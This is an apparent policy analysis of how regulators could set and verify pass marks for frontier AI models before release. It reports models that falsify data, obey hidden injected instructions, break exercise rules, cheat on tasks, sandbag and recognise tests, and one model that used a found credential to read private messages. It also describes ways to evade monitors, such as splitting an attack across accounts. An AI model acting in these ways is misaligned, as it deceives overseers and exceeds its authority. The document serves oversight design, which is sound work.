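Whether GPT-6.2 Astra passes would depend on the kind of mark chosen. With its safeguards off, its median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, so it would fail the invented $10,000 mark by a factor of about 60. Under a relative mark, the result would depend on the measure. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both solved the network every time, but GPT-6 Astra's median run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours. Under a mark tied to safeguards, OpenAI would instead have to show that outsiders could not get past the filters within a stated number of hours.

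A pass mark tied to safeguards is usually best for hosted models, because it lets people use a capable model for legitimate work. Open-weight models need an absolute mark, because users can remove their safeguards. A comparison with existing models is more useful as a defence that a developer can raise after failing than as a pass mark, provided the developer must prove that the other model gives the same help and can no longer be withdrawn.

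### How developers word their thresholds

Developers' own thresholds are the obvious starting point for a legal standard, but most describe an ability without specifying a test score. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyber risk if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Anthropic's 2025 policy set one threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons of mass destruction. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework referred to extra expected harm "at severe scale".

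"Hardened" means strengthened against attack, but it does not specify how much. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level after the model broke out of a protected browser and took full control of a protected operating system. The security company Irregular, which tested Astra with OpenAI's cooperation, also found a sharp improvement. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Gooding notes that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and that Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

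An evaluator who relied only on Irregular's tests could reasonably have placed Astra below the threshold. OpenAI's browser test shows how close such a decision can be. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but investigators then discovered that the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. A laboratory that stopped after 30 hours would have had to decide whether the weaker browser counted as hardened. AISI later said that the Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's rating, although Zero Energy is a company network, not a browser.

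The word "significantly" causes the same trouble in biology. Most of the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues were undergraduates, half of them in biological sciences, so they were similar to the people Anthropic's threshold describes. One evaluator could call a 1.4-fold improvement significant because even a small rise in the number of people able to make a virus is dangerous, while another could disagree because the two groups completed the main tasks at almost the same rate. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that experts have not agreed on how much help for novices is meaningful.

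A regulator can use a developer's threshold only after replacing these words with conditions that a laboratory can check. For "hardened", it could specify the current public version of a browser on a published list, with every default protection on and all updates installed. It could set the limit at one working attack in ten attempts of 48 hours each. The developer might think the limit too strict, but two laboratories would be testing against the same conditions.

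### Error rates for a tool with unknown uses

Reliability is harder to put into a pre-release standard, because the acceptable error rate depends on the job. One wrong answer in a hundred is tolerable in film recommendations but not in drug doses, and the developer of a general-purpose model does not know how its customers will use it. Whoever builds a product for a particular use is usually better placed to set an error limit, as medical device makers already must.

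Reliability also depends on the length of the task. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake 37 per cent of the time, if the errors are independent and it cannot correct them. At 99.9 per cent per step, that rises to 90 per cent. A useful reliability figure therefore includes the length of the task. AISI, for example, estimates that, under its test conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

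Some failures are unwelcome in almost any use, so a standard could limit them even if its drafters don't know how customers will use the model. These include breaking the rules of a task, obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document, falsifying results and taking serious actions that nobody authorised. The Decoder reported AISI's figures on rule-breaking, and Gooding summarises results for the others. The limits in the last column are invented.

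| Failure | Recent results | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules of a hacking exercise | Between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, across five models | 1% of runs |
| Obeys hidden instructions within 15 attempts | GPT-6 Astra 8.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol 27% | 1% |
| Falsifies data in a research task | Astra 17 of 10,000 runs; Sol 36 of 100 | 1 in 1,000 runs |
| Draws a flag for serious misbehaviour in simulated office work | Astra 34 of 54,218 tasks; Sol 73 | 1 in 10,000 tasks |

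In one of the flagged office tasks, Astra used a password-like credential it had found to read private messages. A rate of 34 in 54,218 is about 1 in 1,600. At that rate, a service that handled 10 million similar tasks a day would produce more than 6,000 such cases daily, so the limit for a widely used model may have to be much stricter than the limit for a specialist one.

None of the models in the table would meet the suggested limits, so making the limits a condition of release now would keep all of these models off the market, mostly for failures far less serious than helping with a weapon. A legislature could first require developers to publish these rates from a common set of tests, then make the limits binding once several models can meet them.

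## Judging what a test result proves

A test can prove that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe. If a model gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent, and does so again when testers repeat the request, it has that ability, however many other requests it refused. But a model that refuses 1,000 such requests may still answer the next one. Testers can use statistics to quantify the remaining uncertainty, but only if the test is sound. If the questions have leaked, for example, a pass can be misleading no matter how many trials a laboratory runs.

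### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails a fraction p of the time and a laboratory runs n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set that chance at 5 per cent and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the laboratory can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent, or 3 divided by 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) explains that the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a service gets 10 million requests a day of the kind tested, a limit of 0.3 per cent allows up to 30,000 failures daily.

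| Clean independent trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day among 10 million relevant requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

One failure in the last row would raise the number of trials needed from 3 million to about 4.7 million. *CORE-RL* (2026) shows that the number needed keeps growing quickly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. Millions of trials may be affordable for short questions, but not for long exercises. A successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy network typically cost $168, so 3 million runs at that price would cost about $500 million.

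Existing tests are far smaller. AdvBench, a public test set, has 520 harmful requests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a model that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 59 per cent chance of completing AdvBench with no failures, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 95 per cent chance. Kaur also compares a failure rate of one in 1,000 with half that rate. A result with no failures shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3, while a single failure shifts them towards the higher rate by a factor of 1.5.

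These figures are correct only if the trials are independent, and often they aren't. Test writers usually produce many questions from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Suppose a laboratory writes 1,000 questions from 40 templates, and the answers within each template have a correlation of only 0.1. After the standard correction, those questions count as about 294 independent ones, and the highest plausible failure rate rises from 0.3 to about 1 per cent.

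Developers often leave out the numbers needed for this arithmetic. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials. Even exact counts can mislead. Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 had given a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful, a number that matters more to users.

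A reported zero needs the same scrutiny. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in "0% of cases" in one test. If there were no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent after 100 runs, but only 0.03 per cent after 10,000. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that readers cannot be sure "0%" means zero failures unless the developer gives the number of trials or explains its rounding.

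A laboratory can learn more from each question by estimating how likely a harmful answer is, even when the model normally refuses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. The method takes the ten questions with the highest probabilities, fits a line showing how the highest probability rises with the number of questions, and extends it to many more questions. When forecasting the risk from 90,000 questions using only 900, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. These forecasts are useful as warnings but too imprecise for a strict pass mark. The method also assumes that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers.

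### Near misses and repeated attacks

When a test has a numerical pass mark, some models that fall short of the standard will pass by luck. China's standard requires acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of 1,000 questions. A model that answers acceptably 89 per cent of the time would pass about 17 per cent of the time. If its developer could submit four slightly different versions, each with a fresh sample of questions, at least one would pass about half the time.

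An agency could require 916 acceptable answers instead of 900. The 89 per cent model would then pass only about once in 200 attempts, but a model with a true rate of 91 per cent, which should pass, would fail nearly three times in four. Asking 10,000 questions works better. The 89 per cent model would then pass at the original 90 per cent mark less than once in 1,000 attempts, and the 91 per cent model would almost always pass.

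A low failure rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. An attack that works once in 100 tries has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) finds that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by a factor of ten or more in how many failures they would produce at scale. A safeguard test should therefore allow a stated number of attempts and count the model as safe only if it withstands all of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one jailbreak test this way.

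### Getting the most out of a model

More trials won't help if testers don't bring out what the model can do. This work, called elicitation, can change a score greatly. Different test software raised GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent, and a larger token budget improved results on AISI's simulated company network by up to 59 per cent.

Test results also depend on how the prompts are worded. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models distinguish tests from real use. A fixed set of questions, chosen because it worked well on one model, could understate another model's ability by up to 0.08 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. A laboratory that reuses prompts developed on an older model may therefore underestimate a newer one.

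A test can also be too easy to find a model's limits. In a preliminary evaluation, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR (2026) could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities from those tasks alone.

A model might even hold back deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) points out that testing with prompts alone gives only a lower bound on capability. Researchers study sandbagging in models they have trained to hide an ability. A 2025 comparison recommended further training to recover the ability, and *Reference-Grafting* found that changing the model's internal activity, which takes few resources, could work just as well. Outside testers can use these methods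 on open-weight models, but for a hosted model they need the developer's help.

The best remedy is to give testers at least the resources of a likely attacker, including tools, long running times and the ability to train the model further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses developers' policies partly by this criterion, and criticises one policy for omitting its assumptions about attackers' resources.

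The testers should also try their methods on a model known to have the dangerous ability, to see how often they find it. Suppose they find it nine times in ten, and would wrongly report it in a harmless model one time in ten. Kaur calculates that one unsuccessful campaign would then shift the odds towards safety by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would at a failure rate of one in 1,000. The campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it includes, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. Even then, the ability may be better hidden in the new model than in the one used for the check, and attackers may invent better methods after the release.

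### Leaked questions

Test questions can end up in a model's training data, so that the model remembers the answers instead of working them out. Researchers call this contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect by training a small model on ordinary data mixed with the questions from six benchmarks. The model scored an average of 10.8 points higher on those benchmarks than a version trained only on ordinary data.

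*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked test questions in four public models from Chinese developers. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other questions from the same tests and copied a spelling mistake in one of them. It reproduced 96 per cent of one programming test, with the answers.

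When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, ERNIE's average across 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last. This adjustment is harsh, because the model might have answered some of those questions correctly anyway. But two of the other models lost less than two points, so a model can score high without leaks.

Contamination can also affect a model after training. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test in which the model searches the web for obscure facts. Answers to the test had leaked onto public websites. In some cases Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

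Contamination makes some tests too strict and others too lenient. A model that has memorised questions about virology will look more dangerous than it is, and officials may impose safeguards it doesn't need. One that has learned to refuse the exact requests in a safeguard test will look safer than it is. Keeping test content secret therefore matters most for tests of safeguards and behaviour.

The usual remedy is to write new questions and keep them secret. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) generated new problems automatically and found that models were much worse at guessing missing parts of these problems than at guessing missing parts of older benchmarks, although some of the new problems still seemed to contain guessable patterns. Another option is to alter familiar tasks. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success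 rate fell from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent on altered versions of 89 programming tasks, though some of the altered versions may simply have been harder.

A laboratory that tests a hosted model with new questions sends them to the developer's computers, so whether they stay secret depends partly on what the developer does with its records. Replacing the questions for every model avoids this problem but makes models harder to compare.

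### Models that recognise a test

Frontier models can often tell a test from real use. Li and colleagues gave 12 models transcripts from both and asked which were which. For a random pair of one test transcript and one real one, the models would rate the test transcript as more test-like between 76 and 89 per cent of the time. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model did best. Chinese developers' models went from almost no such ability to nearly the level of American models within months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

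These results show what a model can recognise when asked, and researchers also count how often it mentions the possibility unprompted. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-6 Astra did so in 41.1 per cent of samples, and in 50.6 per cent at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI reports that Apollo saw little misbehaviour in its tests but did not treat this as substantial evidence about the model, partly because of these rates and partly because it had only three days.

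A model's unprompted comments are a poor guide to whether it recognises that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites AISI's tests of two Anthropic models. When AISI asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned the possibility unprompted in 2.3 per cent of cases, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

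Signals inside a model can show that it has recognised a test, even when this doesn't appear in its output. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a study that found such signals in about 26 per cent of problems on a coding test and 16 per cent of cases in a test of destructive behaviour, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude.

The evidence on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. In a quick experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7 per cent of runs, down from 34, but Fable 5.1 still cheated in 53 per cent, down from 57. The experiment used a single artificial task, and peralice calls the results "very tentative".

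By contrast, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that all six models in its OpenAI study behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

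A model that recognises a test may behave well because it expects to be graded, or badly because it thinks nothing in the test is real. An official therefore can't correct a score by subtracting a fixed amount for recognition. Developers could help by reporting how recognition changes behaviour as well as how often it occurs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found internal signs of recognition connected to a choice or action in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. The company gave little indication of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse.

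The most promising remedy is to build tests from real tasks. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff and had Astra redo the final step of each, with another model simulating the computer's replies. A third model tried to tell the original records from the simulated ones, and picked the simulated one as the original 42.6 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for a perfect simulation. Even so, Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76 per cent of the original records, which came from a mixture of models.

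Tests built from ordinary work can't show what a model would do with a rare chance to cause a catastrophe, because ordinary work almost never offers one. For such cases, *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit that narrows the claim a developer makes from a test result. The developer might then have to say only that the model behaved safely in conditions the model could probably recognise as a test, which is a weaker claim than a release standard needs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

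### When the tested model isn't the one people use

Outside testers often get a model before it is finished. Anthropic published METR's findings with Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, but they dated from 23 September and concerned an early version, according to METR (2026). Apollo received a "near-final" version of Astra. Small changes late in training may not matter, but an outsider can't tell without repeating some of the tests.

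The safeguards may differ as well. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers get. This is the right way to measure what the model itself would do, but it doesn't show how safe the finished product is.

Conversely, testing only the public product can hide what the model itself can do. When the research company Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, Anthropic's safeguards sent about 8 per cent of the tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the final score blended the two. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable refused nearly every biology and cybersecurity question. A drafter who mistook those refusals for a lack of ability would badly underestimate what the model could do if someone got past the safeguards.

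Test questions may also differ from the questions real users ask. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On a common measure of wording, the requests in the test sets were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The difference is partly intentional, since most users aren't attackers. But Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so it is hard to check whether the tests resemble those.

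A standard can partly address this by requiring tests both with and without safeguards, on a version whose weights and settings the laboratory has recorded. Before release, the laboratory would repeat a random sample of the tests on the final version. Neither step shows what will happen when customers connect the model to tools the laboratory never tried.

### How other industries use imperfect tests

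Imperfect tests still catch gross dangers. A model that fails once in 100 requests has a 99.5 per cent chance of failing at least one of AdvBench's 520. Passing all 520 is therefore good evidence of a lower failure rate, since a model that fails once in 200 requests is about 14 times as likely to do so.

Kaur even finds that, at this rate, a clean record is stronger evidence than a single failure. A model that fails once in 100 requests would normally fail about five times in 520, so a single failure also suggests that the true rate is lower.

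A test is also more convincing when a model falls far short of a dangerous ability. GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack, so better prompts or a few leaked answers were unlikely to turn it into a capable attacker. Either would matter much more for a model that completed 28 steps. A short screening test is therefore enough for clearly weak models.

Regulators in other industries also rely on imperfect tests. A crash test reproduces only a few of the ways a car can crash. A drug trial with 3,000 patients has about a 74 per cent chance of missing a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. Kaur notes that early drug regulators treated a lack of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety, and that disasters such as thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, led to stricter rules. Regulators kept using trials but required them to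 be large enough to support the claims that companies wanted to make, which is a sensible model for AI.

The comparison works for frequent, limited harms that officials can correct after release. The Boeing 737 MAX passed its certification despite a fatal design fault, but regulators could ground it once they knew. A government with an emergency power could similarly withdraw a hosted model that turned out to give bad medical advice. It couldn't recall a model whose weights had been published, and withdrawing a model after its first disaster would help little if that disaster were an epidemic.

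Unlike cars, AI models also face attackers who search for their weakest points. A criminal can try thousands of prompts and publish the one that works. The Fable 5 jailbreak happened despite thousands of hours of testing.

Products other than AI models can also recognise tests. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Measurements on the road had exposed the difference. Because Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, investigators could find it and punish the company. A language model, however, can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and its developer may not know how this affects the results.

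Car regulators also have decades of accident and injury research connecting a dummy's chest measurements with deaths on the road. AI testers have no comparable record connecting scores on a virology test with epidemics. Kaur concludes that for sufficiently rare harms, the AI evaluation field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and require other kinds of evidence. The failure rate below which this applies depends on how many trials testers can run. With a limit of 100,000 independent trials, Kaur puts it at about 1 in 70,000, because below that rate even a test with no failures would not double the odds that the model is safe.

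## Running the review, deciding on release and keeping the decision current

A reviewer must decide by a fixed date, using tests that cannot prove a model safe and whatever other evidence the developer supplies. Much depends on practical arrangements that a drafter can easily overlook, such as which version of the model the testers get, who pays them and whether they may publish their findings.

### From submission to draft report

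Testers first need the right versions of the model. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it received the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual safeguards. It could also read the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI answered written questions about risk. All of this is a reasonable minimum for a statute to require. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that by default testers get versions intended for the public, with deeper access when an evaluation needs it. Under a voluntary arrangement, OpenAI decides which evaluations need deeper access.

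Testers also need documents and someone to explain them. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of its own internal review, and five passages that it had cut from the public version of its risk report. A developer that took a week over each answer could use up most of a short review. Time spent waiting for an overdue answer should therefore not count towards the review period.

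Handing over an unreleased model creates a security risk. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May they tried to reach its internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Testing on the developer's computers avoids handing over the weights but may reveal the test questions to the developer. For classified tests, the agency would therefore probably need its own copy of the weights, a secure place to run it and staff with security clearances. The developer would still need an unclassified account of the results with enough detail to respond to them.

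The developer should then have a few days to correct factual errors in the draft report. In May 2026, when Anthropic was about to revise a risk report that METR had reviewed, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a working jailbreak, but the officials deciding on the release should hear about it immediately.

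### Is 30 or 45 days enough?

The June 2026 executive order offers the government up to 30 days with a model, and a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days. Outside testers have often had less time. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given some testers only days, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

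METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered models used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment window was four weeks, but the public report came out about two months after the window closed.

Public figures on the time and staff CAISI devotes to each model are hard to find. AISI had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. METR lists 25 technical staff apart from its leadership, and it works with several developers and the EU's AI Office. A law requiring reviews of every frontier model could easily create more work than these bodies can handle.

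A 30-day review might run like this:

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Set up access and check that the model performs as the developer reported |
| 4–17 | Run the tests with safeguards on and off; try to get past the safeguards |
| 18–21 | Read the records of surprising results and repeat those tests |
| 22–24 | Write the draft report |
| 25–27 | Receive the developer's reply |
| 28–30 | Decide |

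Computers can run hundreds of tests in parallel, so the four days for reading are likely to be the tightest. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows why. METR was estimating the model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

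Someone has to read the records to find such problems. If 2,000 test runs each take ten minutes to read, six people will need about seven working days. AI can do a first pass, but people still have to check what it flags and a sample of the rest.

Thirty days is therefore enough to repeat established tests on a model that resembles its predecessor. Forty-five days would also give the developer time to repair a safeguard and the testers time to test it again. Neither period is long enough to run a new trial with novices or build a harder test network. Hong and colleagues' trial with novices took eight weeks in the laboratory alone, and AISI took five months to build a harder network.

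It would help to start the review before the model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A developer could submit an early version three months before the planned release, leaving the last 30 days for checking the final one. The agency should also be able to extend a review once, perhaps by 15 days, if it names the unresolved test.

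### Who should run the tests?

| Who tests | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Full access, the most computing power and the best knowledge of the model | It loses money if the model fails |
| A hired auditor | Outside methods, and experience with several developers | It wants more work, and may need permission to publish |
| A government body | It can run classified tests and has no product to sell | It may be short of staff or under political pressure |
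| Embedded outsiders | They can watch training and internal use | The company controls their access, and they may grow close to its staff |

Some experiments are too expensive for anyone but a developer. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained a version for misuse to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few outside laboratories could have repeated this. OpenAI instead showed its methods and results to outside assessors over several weeks, changed the process in response to their advice, and published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations. An agency could also have developers run such experiments and outside assessors review them, provided that the agency picked the assessors.

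Hired testers have had little freedom to publish. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors and says payment never depends on the results. But the contract excerpts it released in November 2025 require testers to get written approval before publishing, and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. A tester who found a dangerous ability before release could therefore have needed OpenAI's permission to warn the public.

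METR's report on GPT-5.6 also needed OpenAI's approval. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and the review changed no conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

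Embedded evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*. In November, OpenAI described its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developer's control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception,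 and says that its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms of the other two agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's risk teams do | Anthropic cannot veto findings, but can redact set categories and decides what falls within them |
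| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | OpenAI can request redactions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and METR | Samples and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
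| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internal workings of models | The main readers are OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

A developer's redactions can remove most of the key evidence from a published review. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

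METR did use its freedom to disagree in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company might prefer to keep such a finding quiet. But METR published it on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July, which would be too late for a release decision.

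Transluce's agreement has a different drawback. Transluce will see at least one internal-only model but can publish nothing about it, even though pre-release reviews are meant to cover models at that stage. The unredacted report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A statute could require that the regulator receive it too, and could let the regulator settle disputes about what the public may read.

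Critics objected that the access fell short of the "employee-like access" OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who pointed out that assessors cannot read internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. The critics are right that these conversations matter, because an outsider often does not know which records to request until an employee mentions a problem. An employee with a concern may also stay silent if the company will be told about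 the meeting.

### Conflicts of interest and qualifications

METR does not accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, still considers it too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. The second objection is more serious because METR can address social ties by disclosing them or reassigning staff, but only a law can stop a developer from ending an inspection.

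Commercial ties are a greater worry. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm Accenture would also evaluate its models, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also has a business group that helps clients adopt Anthropic's models. Accenture could therefore lose business too if a finding kept one of those models off the market.

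An agency could avoid much of this by charging developers a fee and assigning the evaluators itself. It could also rotate evaluators so that the same team doesn't review every model from a developer. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to rotate off after five years, though five years would be far too long for AI.

There is no agreement on what an AI auditor must know. Anthropic asks for expertise in how evaluations can go wrong. EconoTimes reports a similar call from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who also warned that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers the conditions evaluators work under, but the companies in the White House Accord must hire auditors by 31 December without any common test of competence. A practical exam would be better than a list of degrees. Candidates could examine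 several models, some with a dangerous ability hidden by the examiners, and the agency would license those who found most of these abilities without raising many false alarms.

### Turning evidence into a decision

With a fixed pass mark, officials need only compare a model's score with the mark, which makes favouritism difficult. But the score may be much less certain than it looks. If the pass mark for GPT-5.6 had been a maximum time horizon of 24 hours, the model would have passed at 11.3 hours or failed at 71, depending on how METR treated cheating.

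METR used expert judgement instead. It considered other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of its competitors. This was reasonable, but another expert could have weighed the same evidence differently, and a developer would have struggled to predict the outcome.

A safety case is a developer's structured argument that its model is safe enough for a stated use. The developer supports each claim with evidence and says what would make the claim false, which makes the reasoning easier to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's claims.

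Take the invented model that took over a simulated power-grid network in three of ten attempts with its safeguards off. Its developer might claim that offering the hosted model to the public will not materially raise the chance of a successful attack on a grid. The rest of the case might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Developer's evidence | How a reviewer would attack it |
|---|---|---|
| A filter blocks requests for grid attacks | It missed 1 of 100 test attacks | Find out whether the attacks were all alike; have a new team write others |
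| Monitors catch attacks that get through | They missed 2 of 50 staged attacks | Split an attack among several accounts so that each part looks harmless |
| Staff can stop an attack within an hour | A drill took 20 minutes | Hold another drill on a Sunday night without warning |
| Nobody can steal the weights | A security audit found no serious flaw | Check whether the audit covered employees and AI agents with access |

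The reviewer should also check whether the safeguards would fail on the same attacks. If the filter and the monitors use the same software to recognise an attack, a prompt that gets past one will probably get past the other. The true rate at which attacks escape both could then be close to 1 in 100, rather than the 1 in 2,500 that the developer might calculate by multiplying 1 in 100 by 2 in 50.

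The gaps in a case can matter more than its claims. This case does not mention customers who connect the model to real industrial equipment, so a reviewer should ask for another claim that covers that use or a ban on it.

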